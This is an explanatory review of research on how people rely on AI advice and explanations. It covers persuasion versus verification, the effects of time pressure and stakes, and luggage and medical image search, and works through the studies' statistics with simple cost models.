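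Suppose, for example, that someone thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and loses ten cents for each wrong answer. Accepting the advice unchecked then costs them two cents on average, so checking is worthwhile only if they value the effort at less than that. If a wrong answer costs a dollar, the limit rises to twenty cents. If the AI is right 98% of the time and a wrong answer costs ten cents, the limit is only a fifth of a cent. It can therefore be sensible to check a very accurate AI so little that its rare errors get through. A deadline makes checking even less worthwhile.

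The map in the treasure hunt gives players no way to check the number of moves stated in the message, so by Fok and Weld's standard the message can do little except persuade them.

### Puzzles in pictures and in words

The same kind of explanation may help people check an AI's answer in one task and not in another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with picture puzzles and one with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. In the puzzles, called RAVEN matrices, a person works out how shapes change across a grid and picks the missing panel from eight candidates.

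In the first experiment, explanations made people more confident in their answers but not more accurate. The 27 participants answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote some of the explanations, and the others were heatmaps for answers from another model, DCNet. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

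The other two experiments compared separate groups of 20 people. Each person answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. Cohen and colleagues measured how often people agreed with right advice and how often they recovered from wrong advice by rejecting it and finding the right answer.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
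|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Picture puzzles | Probability of each candidate | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On picture puzzles, the written explanations seem to have persuaded people. Those who read them agreed most with correct advice but recovered from only 13 of 80 wrong recommendations, while people who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of 80. An earlier version of the paper called results like these a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without improving decisions, and sometimes make decisions worse.

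Cohen and colleagues dropped that phrase in a later version, whose title refers to different strategies for different tasks. The more cautious wording fits the results better. Neither recovery (p = .055) nor accuracy (53.5% to 60.5%) differed significantly among the four groups with AI help. People without AI help scored 24.6%, so nearly all of the benefit came from seeing the AI's answer. The LSAT results were also evidence against a general claim that written explanations mislead people.

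Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. The written explanations came with Claude's answers and the probabilities came with DCNet's, and the researchers chose each group's ten puzzles separately. People may have recovered more often from DCNet's errors because that group's puzzles were easier. A list of probabilities also shows which answer the AI ranked second, which helps someone who doubts its top choice.

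Persuasion also does less damage with eight candidates than in a yes-or-no task, because people who reject wrong advice often pick another wrong answer. If they found the right answer a quarter of the time after rejecting wrong advice, persuasion that raised acceptance of right and wrong advice equally would help with any AI that was right more than 20% of the time.

On the LSAT questions, people's accuracy was 24 points higher when they saw the AI's written explanations than when they saw only its answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting right advice more often and 8 from recovering more often from wrong advice. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four possible answers, which may have made the answers easier to compare. In the earlier version, they suggested that written reasons suit a task that is already in words, whereas people solving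 picture puzzles have to translate the sentences back into shapes.

People who saw the AI's explanations answered 72.5% of the LSAT questions correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone. It is unclear whether this was complementary performance, because no group answered the questions without help. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, probably by mistake, so the strength of the evidence on recovery is uncertain. Even with explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

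### Whether people look

People can check an explanation only if they read it. Most participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) did not read the explanations carefully, though the researchers had assumed they would. In the study, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a prediction, saw an AI's advice and then decided again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw which facts about the student had mattered most to the AI's advice, shown as highlights in a table, a bar chart or a text.

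The researchers tested participants' attention with an instruction, hidden in one explanation, to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown it, 87% missed it. Even decisions made in under two seconds were as accurate as slower ones, so these participants were not simply clicking through the task. But the instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so they had little reason to read further. Across the experiment, participants spent 54% as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

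If people stop reading an explanation once they see that the AI agrees with them, they will miss any mistakes they share with the AI, even if the explanation reveals them clearly.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could somewhat tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% alone to 72.3% with the AI, about the same as the AI's 73%.

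Text explanations seem to have worked almost entirely by persuasion on people with no previous experience of AI, who switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. People with experience switched less often and more selectively, in 51.1% of cases where the AI was right and 36.9% where it was wrong. These breakdowns come from an unplanned exploratory analysis. The researchers also ran the text and bar-chart groups in a second round with a different AI, so some of the differences between formats may come from the AI system.

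The format of an explanation can also affect how well people check it once they read it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, on problems that involved arithmetic, logic or combining facts from several texts. The researchers put a single error into some of the reasoning and asked people to find it.

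People did best with plain step-by-step reasoning. They located the error 95.5% of the time and saw an error that wasn't there in 7.7% of the sound examples. When the reasoning began with a plan and then carried it out, they located the error 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms in 19.2% of the sound examples. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan format (26%) than the plain steps (22%). The format that most people chose as best for critical evaluation broke the problem into smaller ones. People who used it found 90.5% of the errors but had the highest false-alarm rate, 20.8%.

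Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the lowest and highest false-alarm rates probably represent about two and five mistakes. The difference between plain steps and plans in how well people located errors is less likely to be due to chance. Participants also rated plain steps highest for how far they would rely on the reasoning (4.04 out of 5), so here the ratings favoured the format that was easiest to check. But Lim and colleagues did not ask anyone to accept or reject advice, and people who find a flawed step do not always overrule the answer.

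### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. In each study, people sorted cases into categories, and different groups received different kinds of help. People who had an AI's advice with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations would equal about 1.4 points.

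About half of the variation in results across the 68 comparisons with advice alone reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance (I² = 50%). Most of this came from five unusual results. Without them, the share fell to 15%, while the average effect hardly changed, at 0.10.

Haag found larger effects in studies with a higher risk of bias. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 and its confidence interval included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). The type of explanation made no detectable difference, with effects of 0.11 for feature-importance explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

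The analysis measured only accuracy, so an explanation that helped people decide faster would have shown no benefit. Haag also could not test whether the AI's accuracy changed the effect, because most studies did not report the necessary measures or were too similar to compare. The small average could therefore mean that explanations usually do very little, or that they often persuade people, with gains from accurate AIs and losses from inaccurate ones partly cancelling out.

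## What time pressure does to advice and explanations

An explanation takes time to read, so a person with little time may do better without it. This depends on how much the explanation would improve the decision, how much the decision matters, and what else they could do with the time.

### When an explanation is worth reading

Suppose reading an explanation raises a person's accuracy from a₀ to a₁. A correct decision earns S points more than a wrong one, reading takes t seconds, and each second is worth v points because the person could use it for something else. Reading pays when

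(a₁ − a₀) × S > t × v

This model is only illustrative, and nobody does this calculation in an emergency. Suppose accuracy is 0.80 without reading and 0.90 with it, the stake is 10 points, and reading takes 6 seconds. Reading then gains 0.10 × 10, or 1 point, on average. If a second is worth 0.1 points, the time spent reading is worth 0.6 points, so reading is worthwhile. At 0.3 points a second, that time is worth 1.8 points, more than reading gains. The break-even point is about 0.17 points a second.

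The value of a second depends on the kind of time limit. If someone has 20 minutes to handle as many cases as possible and earns an average of 8 points from a case that takes 25 seconds, they give up 0.32 points for each extra second. When each case has its own deadline, reading takes no time away from later cases, but it leaves less time to study the current one.

As seconds become more valuable, people should read less. They then have to fall back on a habit, such as accepting whatever the AI recommends or sticking with their own first answer. Explanations that people can take in at a glance should also gain an advantage over longer ones. For example, a highlight might take one second to read and raise accuracy by only 0.05. If each second is worth 0.1 points, the highlight and the six-second explanation both have a net gain of 0.4 points. If each second is worth 0.3 points, the highlight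 still gains 0.2 points, but the longer explanation loses 0.8.

Human-factors researchers have long argued that people pay attention to information according to its expected value for the task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* draws on this idea and gives it some support. When the system showed that it was only "somewhat" confident in its advice, people took longer to decide, presumably because checking was more likely to be worthwhile. They rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, so the confidence labels did not improve their accuracy overall.

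### Two deadlines for the same decision

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2023) compared two deadlines. People had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a system's advice on the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission. The researchers also varied how much the display showed about the system's reasoning.

The 2024 experiment, from the same research group, used a similar task in which two vehicles differed in arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Each mission gave these three qualities different weights, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's figures. The system recommended one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75% of the time. A low-transparency display showed how the system weighed the three qualities. A high-transparency display added the conditions the system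 took into account and their expected effect on each plan.

In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, people with 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload than people with 25 seconds. Higher transparency improved accuracy, trust in the system and its perceived usability, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline.

In statistical terms, the deadline and the display each have a main effect, which is the average difference one factor makes across the levels of the other. Offsetting the harm would require an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the other. The invented figures below show the difference between main effects and an interaction.

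| | Accuracy at 25 seconds | Accuracy at 12 seconds | Loss from the shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 76% | 68% | 8 points |
| High transparency, no interaction | 84% | 76% | 8 points |
| High transparency, protective interaction | 84% | 82% | 2 points |

Without an interaction, transparency adds 8 points at either deadline, and the shorter deadline takes away 8 points with either display. With the protective interaction, transparency adds 14 points at 12 seconds, which makes up most of the loss from the shorter deadline. Tatasciore and Loft looked for a protective interaction and did not find one. A transparent display may still be well worth having under time pressure, because in the row without an interaction, people with high transparency and 12 seconds do as well as people with low transparency and 25 seconds.

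Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects. If the four averages are independent and equally uncertain, the interaction, which is the difference between two differences, has twice the uncertainty of a main effect. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that transparency helps but too small to show that it helps somewhat more or less at 12 seconds.

According to the cost-of-reading model, a long explanation should help less at 12 seconds, because people have less time to read it. But a good display may save time by doing work people would otherwise do. In the 2024 experiment, people decided faster and reported a lower workload with the more transparent display. They no longer had to work out how rain would affect each vehicle, for example. For an explanation like that, t in the model is negative, so a deadline is not a reason to skip it.

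*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that the gain Tatasciore and Loft found came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. People became better at telling right advice from wrong, but they also became more willing to agree with advice in general. So some of the benefit probably came from persuasion, which does little harm when three-quarters of the advice is right.

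### Advice without reasons

An AI's answer can offset some of the harm of time pressure, even without an explanation. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, people gave their answer and then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time, but it gave no reasons.

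Cutting the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2 lowered people's own accuracy from about 67.6% to 62.8%. With the system's help, accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 77.6%. The system added about 15 percentage points at 2 seconds and 12 at 10 seconds, a statistically significant interaction (p = .007).

People changed their answer more often after a 2-second look (17.7% of the time) than after a 10-second look (14.8%), perhaps because they had more wrong answers to change. The shorter look made people's answers worse but did not affect the system's, so they may have changed more answers without trusting the system more.

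Hua and colleagues expected people under greater time pressure to accept more of the system's errors, but did not find a significant increase. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level after a 2-second look at the faces, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10 seconds. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the researchers could easily have missed a real increase. People also had unlimited time to respond to the system's verdict, though they could no longer see the faces.

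### Working faster on logic puzzles

Swaroop and colleagues put time pressure on the decision itself in experiments where people chose medicines for imaginary aliens. For each alien, people saw the observed symptoms and a set of rules, and had to combine the two to find the best medicine. The AI always explained its advice by naming an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that led to the recommended medicine. People could check this explanation against the rules. Out of every ten puzzles, the AI recommended the best medicine in about six, an acceptable but worse one in two, and a wrong one in two.

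In their first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown at the start of a puzzle was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The design may have hidden a larger effect, because people who had worked with timers kept up their pace after the timers were removed. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked either with or without timers for the whole 20 minutes.

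| When the AI's advice appeared | Timers | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Never | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, timers increased overreliance by 18 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 3. The scoring explains much of this difference, because overreliance includes accepting an acceptable but worse medicine, which earned half a point. The AI recommended something other than the best medicine in 40% of puzzles, so the increase affected only about 7 puzzles in 100, and about half of those still earned the half point. Settling for an acceptable medicine can be sensible for someone with a queue of patients.

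At these average speeds, a person with timers and immediate advice would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 points. With the same advice but no timers, a person would finish about 16 puzzles and score 12 points. With timers and advice only after a first answer, a person would finish about 22 puzzles and score 17 points. The fastest group would therefore score the most, even though it overrelied the most. It would also lose about 8 points to poor or wrong prescriptions, compared with 4 for people who had immediate advice and no timers, so the extra speed would not be worth the errors if a wrong medicine could kill.

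People differed in how much they overrelied on the AI, and the differences were stable. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by overreliance, and how someone behaved in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second. Only the group that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. This is partly circular, since accepting bad advice less often raises a person's score. But most of the pattern remained when the researchers grouped people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and compared their accuracy in the last ten.

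The two groups also responded differently to delayed advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the heavier overreliers were right 55% of the time when advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others were about equally accurate either way, but faster with immediate advice. These comparisons were exploratory and included only the people who saw a random mix of types of help. Short personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would overrely, so a system would probably have to learn this from a person's behaviour.

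### When the advice arrives

Time pressure does not always make people follow advice more. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. Giving people less time for their first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes earlier work in which people were more willing to switch from their first answer to the AI's when they had more time.

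These results make sense if hurried people tend to keep whatever answer they already have, because improving on it takes effort. That answer is the AI's when advice comes with the problem, and their own when they answer before seeing the advice. Time pressure can therefore lead to overreliance in one design and underreliance in another. Swaroop and colleagues' results fit this explanation only in part, because overreliance also rose a little among people who answered first, from 36% to 44%.

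### Highlights and paragraphs under a time limit

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) varied both the pressure and the explanation. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people do barely better than chance. Participants answered, saw advice that was right half the time, and answered again. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier, and a third read an explanation by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had not made the prediction. The researchers gave it the label and asked for a justification, and it could have justified the opposite label just as easily.

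Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The basic scheme paid 50 cents for a correct answer. The second also deducted 80 cents for a wrong one. The third paid the 50 cents only if the person answered correctly within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen.

Under the basic scheme, the written explanations helped people correct wrong first answers and keep right ones. The time limit significantly reduced both (p < .01 for each, not corrected for the number of tests). Both also fell among people who saw highlights, and accuracy fell slightly overall. The loss was larger with text, as the model would predict, since a paragraph takes longer to read than a few coloured words. But the highlights had little benefit to lose, because even without a time limit, people who saw them corrected fewer wrong answers than people with no explanation. The experiment therefore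 gives no example of a quick explanation that stayed useful under time pressure.

Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit made people depend more on the AI, and one participant said that on timed reviews they just went with its answer. Greater dependence would explain why people abandoned more right answers, but it should also have led them to correct more wrong ones, and they corrected fewer. A better description might be that people checked less and followed the AI less selectively. The scores are also rough because each person saw only four right and four wrong pieces of advice under each scheme.

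Participants averaged about 30 seconds per review without a time limit and about 20 with a 30-second limit, even though they gained nothing by finishing early. Some may have wanted a safety margin, since late answers earned nothing. The researchers compare this behavior to choking, in which anxiety makes people perform worse when the stakes are high. Either way, a visible countdown can lead people to spend less time on an explanation than the deadline allows.

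An explanation that is easier to read may save effort without making decisions more accurate. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) compared four explanation formats (a decision tree, a table, a flowchart and highlighted text) for people making medical diagnoses with a conversational AI. People found the decision tree the least mentally demanding (6.87, against 8.35 for the flowchart). Their trust in the AI also differed between formats, but their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly.

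### Pathologists with ten seconds

Professionals also rely on advice more when they have to hurry. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts, most with at least 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside the image. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second timer. After three-quarters of that time, the program blurred the image and the AI's output, but the experts could still submit a late answer.

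The AI's advice always came with an explanation, in a form the researchers chose to suit hurried work. The explanation showed one typical tumour cell and one typical healthy cell, as classified by the AI. Users could also turn on coloured dots that showed how the AI had classified each cell.

The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The reliance score runs from 0 (the pathologist kept their first estimate) to 1 (they adopted the AI's). If the pathologist's first estimate was 40%, the AI's was 60% and the final answer was 50%, reliance would be 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. Mean reliance rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it (p = 0.005), while average confidence hardly changed.

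The measure treats any change from the first estimate as reliance, even when the advice had no influence. Suppose the same pathologist ignored the AI, looked again two weeks later and said 30%. The score would be 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably noisier, which could raise the score without greater reliance on the AI.

A further analysis of the same data, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), makes this less of a worry. It predicted each final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate carried more weight under time pressure, but still slightly less than the pathologist's own. Pathologists depended on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone.

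About 7% of the time, a pathologist had been right alone and then accepted wrong advice. This was no more common with the timer, but when it happened under time pressure, the final estimates were further from the truth. A count of harmful changes would not show this difference, since it treats an error of 6 points the same as one of 30. Overall, the AI still improved the pathologists' accuracy and reduced the damage done by the timer.

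Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, here meaning a readiness to accept mistaken advice that resembles one's own mistake. They report that the bias weakened instead. But the figure they compared (0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it) measures how far pathologists' final estimates stayed from the AI's when their initial estimates were far from it. That figure would also fall if hurried pathologists gave all advice more weight, so the drop may reflect the same increase in reliance.

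Because every piece of advice came with an explanation, the experiment can't show whether the example cells helped, hurt or went unread.

### Explanations that people leave unread

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, watched experienced health care workers use explanations in a simulated pandemic. Patients arrived faster than the hospital could treat them, and each expert worked with an artificial agent to send them to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. In the version where the expert made every decision, the agent gave advice and explained it. Across the team designs, its explanations could state how confident it was, show which facts about the patient had mattered, or say why it preferred one option to another.

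The experts made little use of the explanations during the task, but told interviewers afterwards that the explanations were useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that time pressure or too much trust in the agent may explain the low use. They had already listed the risk that people would ignore explanations under time pressure as a drawback of this kind of advice. This was a small exploratory study of experts' experiences, with no untimed group for comparison, so it can't show which reason was right. It suggests, though, that interviews after a task can make explanations seem more important than they were during it.

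People can also run short of time because several tasks compete for their attention. *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) studied 30 people handling several tasks in a drone-control simulation. An AI helped with one task by raising alerts and giving basic explanations of what it had detected. The researchers varied the overall workload and whether the AI-assisted task had high or low priority.

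When people had more work, they relied more on the AI, especially when its task had low priority. They also verified fewer of its alerts, even though many were false. Alami and colleagues call the extra reliance a proper way to offload work, but see the drop in verification as its downside.

Only the task's priority significantly affected how much people used the explanations. If people weighed the effort of reading as the model assumes, a heavier workload should have led them to open fewer. The explanations may have been so basic that reading them took almost no effort, or 30 people may have been too few to reveal the effect. People did save effort when they were busy, but they did so by checking the alerts less.

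### Higher stakes

Raising the stake should have the opposite effect to raising the value of each second. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* tested something close to this, with another vehicle-assignment task. People could check the system's advice with a calculator, but paid a financial penalty each time. When more money was at stake, they checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice, as the model predicts.

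A more transparent display led people to use the calculator less but did not change how accurate their decisions were. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking. That was reasonable if the display gave them the same information as the calculator, but if it only reassured them, they were lucky that their accuracy did not fall.

People in Haduong and Smith's experiment also took more care when they could lose money. Compared with the basic scheme, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the AI's advice. Their accuracy barely changed, and people with no explanation or a written one became somewhat worse at keeping a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) similarly found that people deliberated longer when the stakes were higher, but also tended to defer more to an AI that was wrong.

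A likely reason for the difference is that extra time let people check their answers in only one of the tasks. They could use a calculator to work out whether one vehicle was better than another, but rereading a hotel review can't establish whether it is fake. A worried person with no way to check may find the AI's answer more attractive.

### More time without better decisions

If explanations failed mainly because of time pressure, they should work when people have plenty of time. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a hiring task. Participants read 16 two-page CVs and decided whether each applicant met the criteria for a management job. An AI made a recommendation for each applicant, and 12 of the 16 were right.

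In one experiment, 328 students had up to 60 seconds for each CV. Some saw a heatmap that coloured the words the AI treated as important. Many complained about the time limit, and some found the heatmaps overwhelming, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 143 other students and no time limit. They then tried simpler bar charts with 320 students. Each bar showed how fully the applicant met one criterion and was green only if they met it completely, so an AI that rejected an applicant with all green bars had clearly made a mistake.

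| Explanation and time limit | Accuracy without advice | With advice alone | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Heatmap, no limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bar charts | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

Adding explanations to advice made no significant difference to accuracy in any of these comparisons. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy when people had unlimited time. Students who received it were right 62.1% of the time, about 11 percentage points below those who had no advice.

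In the model's terms, the problem was that the heatmaps raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, not the value placed on time. With a stake of 10 points and each second worth 0.1 points, that gain would justify less than one second of reading. A heatmap on a CV, like highlighted words in a hotel review, doesn't show whether the advice is right.

The comparison is an imperfect test of time pressure. Without advice, students were only about two points more accurate with unlimited time than with 60 seconds, so the limit may not have hurt their decisions much despite the complaints. The timed and untimed students were also separate samples, and only 95 of the untimed students received advice. Among those 95, explanations were associated with somewhat better decisions when the advice was right and somewhat worse ones when it was wrong. This result was just short of significance (p =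 .070), but it would be expected if explanations persuaded students to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong.

People may also spend extra reading time being persuaded. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropouts, the time people spent on each kind of explanation varied with how well it convinced them to give up their first answer. Reading time alone therefore can't show that people are checking.

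The bar charts should have made the advice easy to check, but when the advice was wrong, students who saw charts were not significantly more accurate than students who saw the advice alone. They were, however, more confident in their decisions. Students also thought correct advice was better when it came with charts.

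## Searching images for a target

Someone looking for a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase has to examine the image piece by piece. If an AI's advice is that there is no knife, they have to search the whole image to check it, which is the work the AI was meant to save.

### How people search and when they stop

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, based their predictions on a simple account of search, the self-terminating model. In this model, a person examines one item at a time and stops on finding the target, or after examining every item if there is no target.

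People take longest to decide that an image contains no target because they have to check every item to be sure. Suppose an image contains 20 items and each takes a quarter of a second to examine. If one of them is the target, the person finds it after examining 10.5 items on average, which takes about 2.6 seconds. If none is, the person has to examine all 20, which takes 5 seconds.

With a 3-second deadline, the person checks only 12 of the 20 items, so they miss the target 40% of the time when there is one. On images without a target, they still answer correctly because they have seen nothing suspicious, though they have less evidence for that answer. In this model, a deadline therefore causes misses but no false alarms.

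Real searches are less orderly. People decide where to look first from a glance at the whole image and from their experience of where targets tend to be. They also often stop before they have looked everywhere. When time is short they can look faster, but they may then miss a target they looked straight at or mistake a harmless object for one, so a deadline can increase false alarms as well as misses.

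### Sensitivity and bias

A person who answers "target" to every image will never miss one, so signal detection measures combine two rates. The hit rate is the share of images with a target in which the person reports one, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without a target in which the person reports one anyway. Sensitivity, or skill at telling targets from non-targets, is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

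The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84. A person with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% therefore has a d′ of 1.28 − (−0.84), or 2.12. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0.

Response bias is often measured as

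c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the same person, c is −½ × (1.28 − 0.84), or −0.22. c is negative when a searcher readily says "target" and positive when the searcher is cautious. A more cautious searcher with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would have the same d′ of 2.12 but a c of +0.22. If half of all images contained a target, both searchers would be right 85% of the time. At an airport, where hardly any bags contain a weapon, the cautious searcher would stop half as many innocent travellers but miss twice as many weapons.

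### Screening luggage with an aid that gave no reasons

In their 2021 experiment, Rieger and colleagues had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. To search it, people used the mouse to move a small window that revealed about 6% of the image at a time. This let the researchers measure how much of each image people searched as well as how long they took. One group had 5 seconds for each image and the other had 10. Half of the images contained a weapon.

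In half of the trials, an automated aid gave its advice before the image appeared. It showed red for a threat and green for no threat, without giving a location or a reason. The aid was right 85% of the time. In every 60 images, it missed one of the 30 weapons and raised a false alarm on 8 of the 30 harmless bags, because designers of safety systems usually prefer false alarms to misses.

People searched much as the model predicts. Correct "threat" answers took 2.8 seconds on average, and correct "no threat" answers took 5.3. People uncovered 27% of the image when it contained a weapon and 47% when it didn't. They never came close to uncovering everything, though part of each image was empty space around the bag.

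The table compares the two deadlines, averaging over trials with and without the aid. Sensitivity is a variant of d′ that allows images with weapons to vary more or less than images without them.

| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Sensitivity | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Bias (c) | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Time to a correct answer | 4.8 s | 3.2 s |
| Extra area uncovered when there was no weapon | 22.7 points | 16.8 points |

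The shorter deadline raised misses by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0 points. People with 5 seconds moved the window faster but gave up sooner on bags without a weapon. The scoring rules probably account for some of the extra misses, since the researchers counted a late answer as "no threat", which was a miss if the bag held a weapon.

The shorter deadline also made people depend more on where they expected a weapon. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. People with 5 seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter, while people with 10 seconds were equally accurate wherever the weapon was.

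The aid did not make up for the lost time. Accuracy was slightly lower with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and sensitivity did not differ significantly. The aid's many false alarms made people more willing to report a threat. Its advice also led them to stop searching sooner when there was no weapon, perhaps because they relied on a green light in place of some of their own searching.

Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people with 5 seconds depended more on the aid than people with 10. Earlier experiments had found greater dependence under time pressure, but with much tighter limits, and the researchers suggest that 5 seconds may not have been short enough to force people to depend on the aid. Depending on it more would hardly have helped, since copying it every time would have given 85% accuracy, a little above the average for people with 5 seconds and well below the average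 for people with 10.

### Why a team can do worse than its aid

A more reliable aid can help more. Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports two experiments from 2022 in which people searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, again uncovering it with the mouse. They worked either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Everyone faced both high and low time pressure, which changed from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other.

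Time pressure lowered people's sensitivity when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. People searched less under time pressure and also searched less with the aid, so they seem to have kept up their performance by following its advice without checking it thoroughly. People with the aid were still less sensitive than the aid alone at every level of time pressure.

This seems odd, because anyone can match an aid by copying it. In theory, a team should do even better. If a person and an aid make independent errors and their evidence is combined perfectly, the team's sensitivity (d′) is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. A person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could therefore reach 3.6 together. This requires the aid to show how strong its evidence is. If it gives only a yes or no, the person could still reach 3 by copying it.

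People lose this advantage when they overrule the aid too often. Suppose an aid is right on 95 of 100 images, and a person overrules it 10 times, catching 4 of its 5 errors and rejecting 6 correct recommendations. The team is then right on only 93 images, even though the person caught 80% of the errors and rejected only about 6% of the good advice. With a yes-or-no answer, overruling improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled recommendations are wrong. A very reliable aid makes few wrong recommendations, and someone who has searched only part of the image will have trouble identifying them.

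Radiologists make a similar mistake with real AI predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude in a working paper that radiologists partly underweight the AI's information relative to their own and neglect the overlap between the two (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers found that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either the radiologist or the AI and rarely to both.

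An explanation might help people see which of the AI's recommendations they should overrule. How well it can do this in an image search depends on whether the AI has reported a target.

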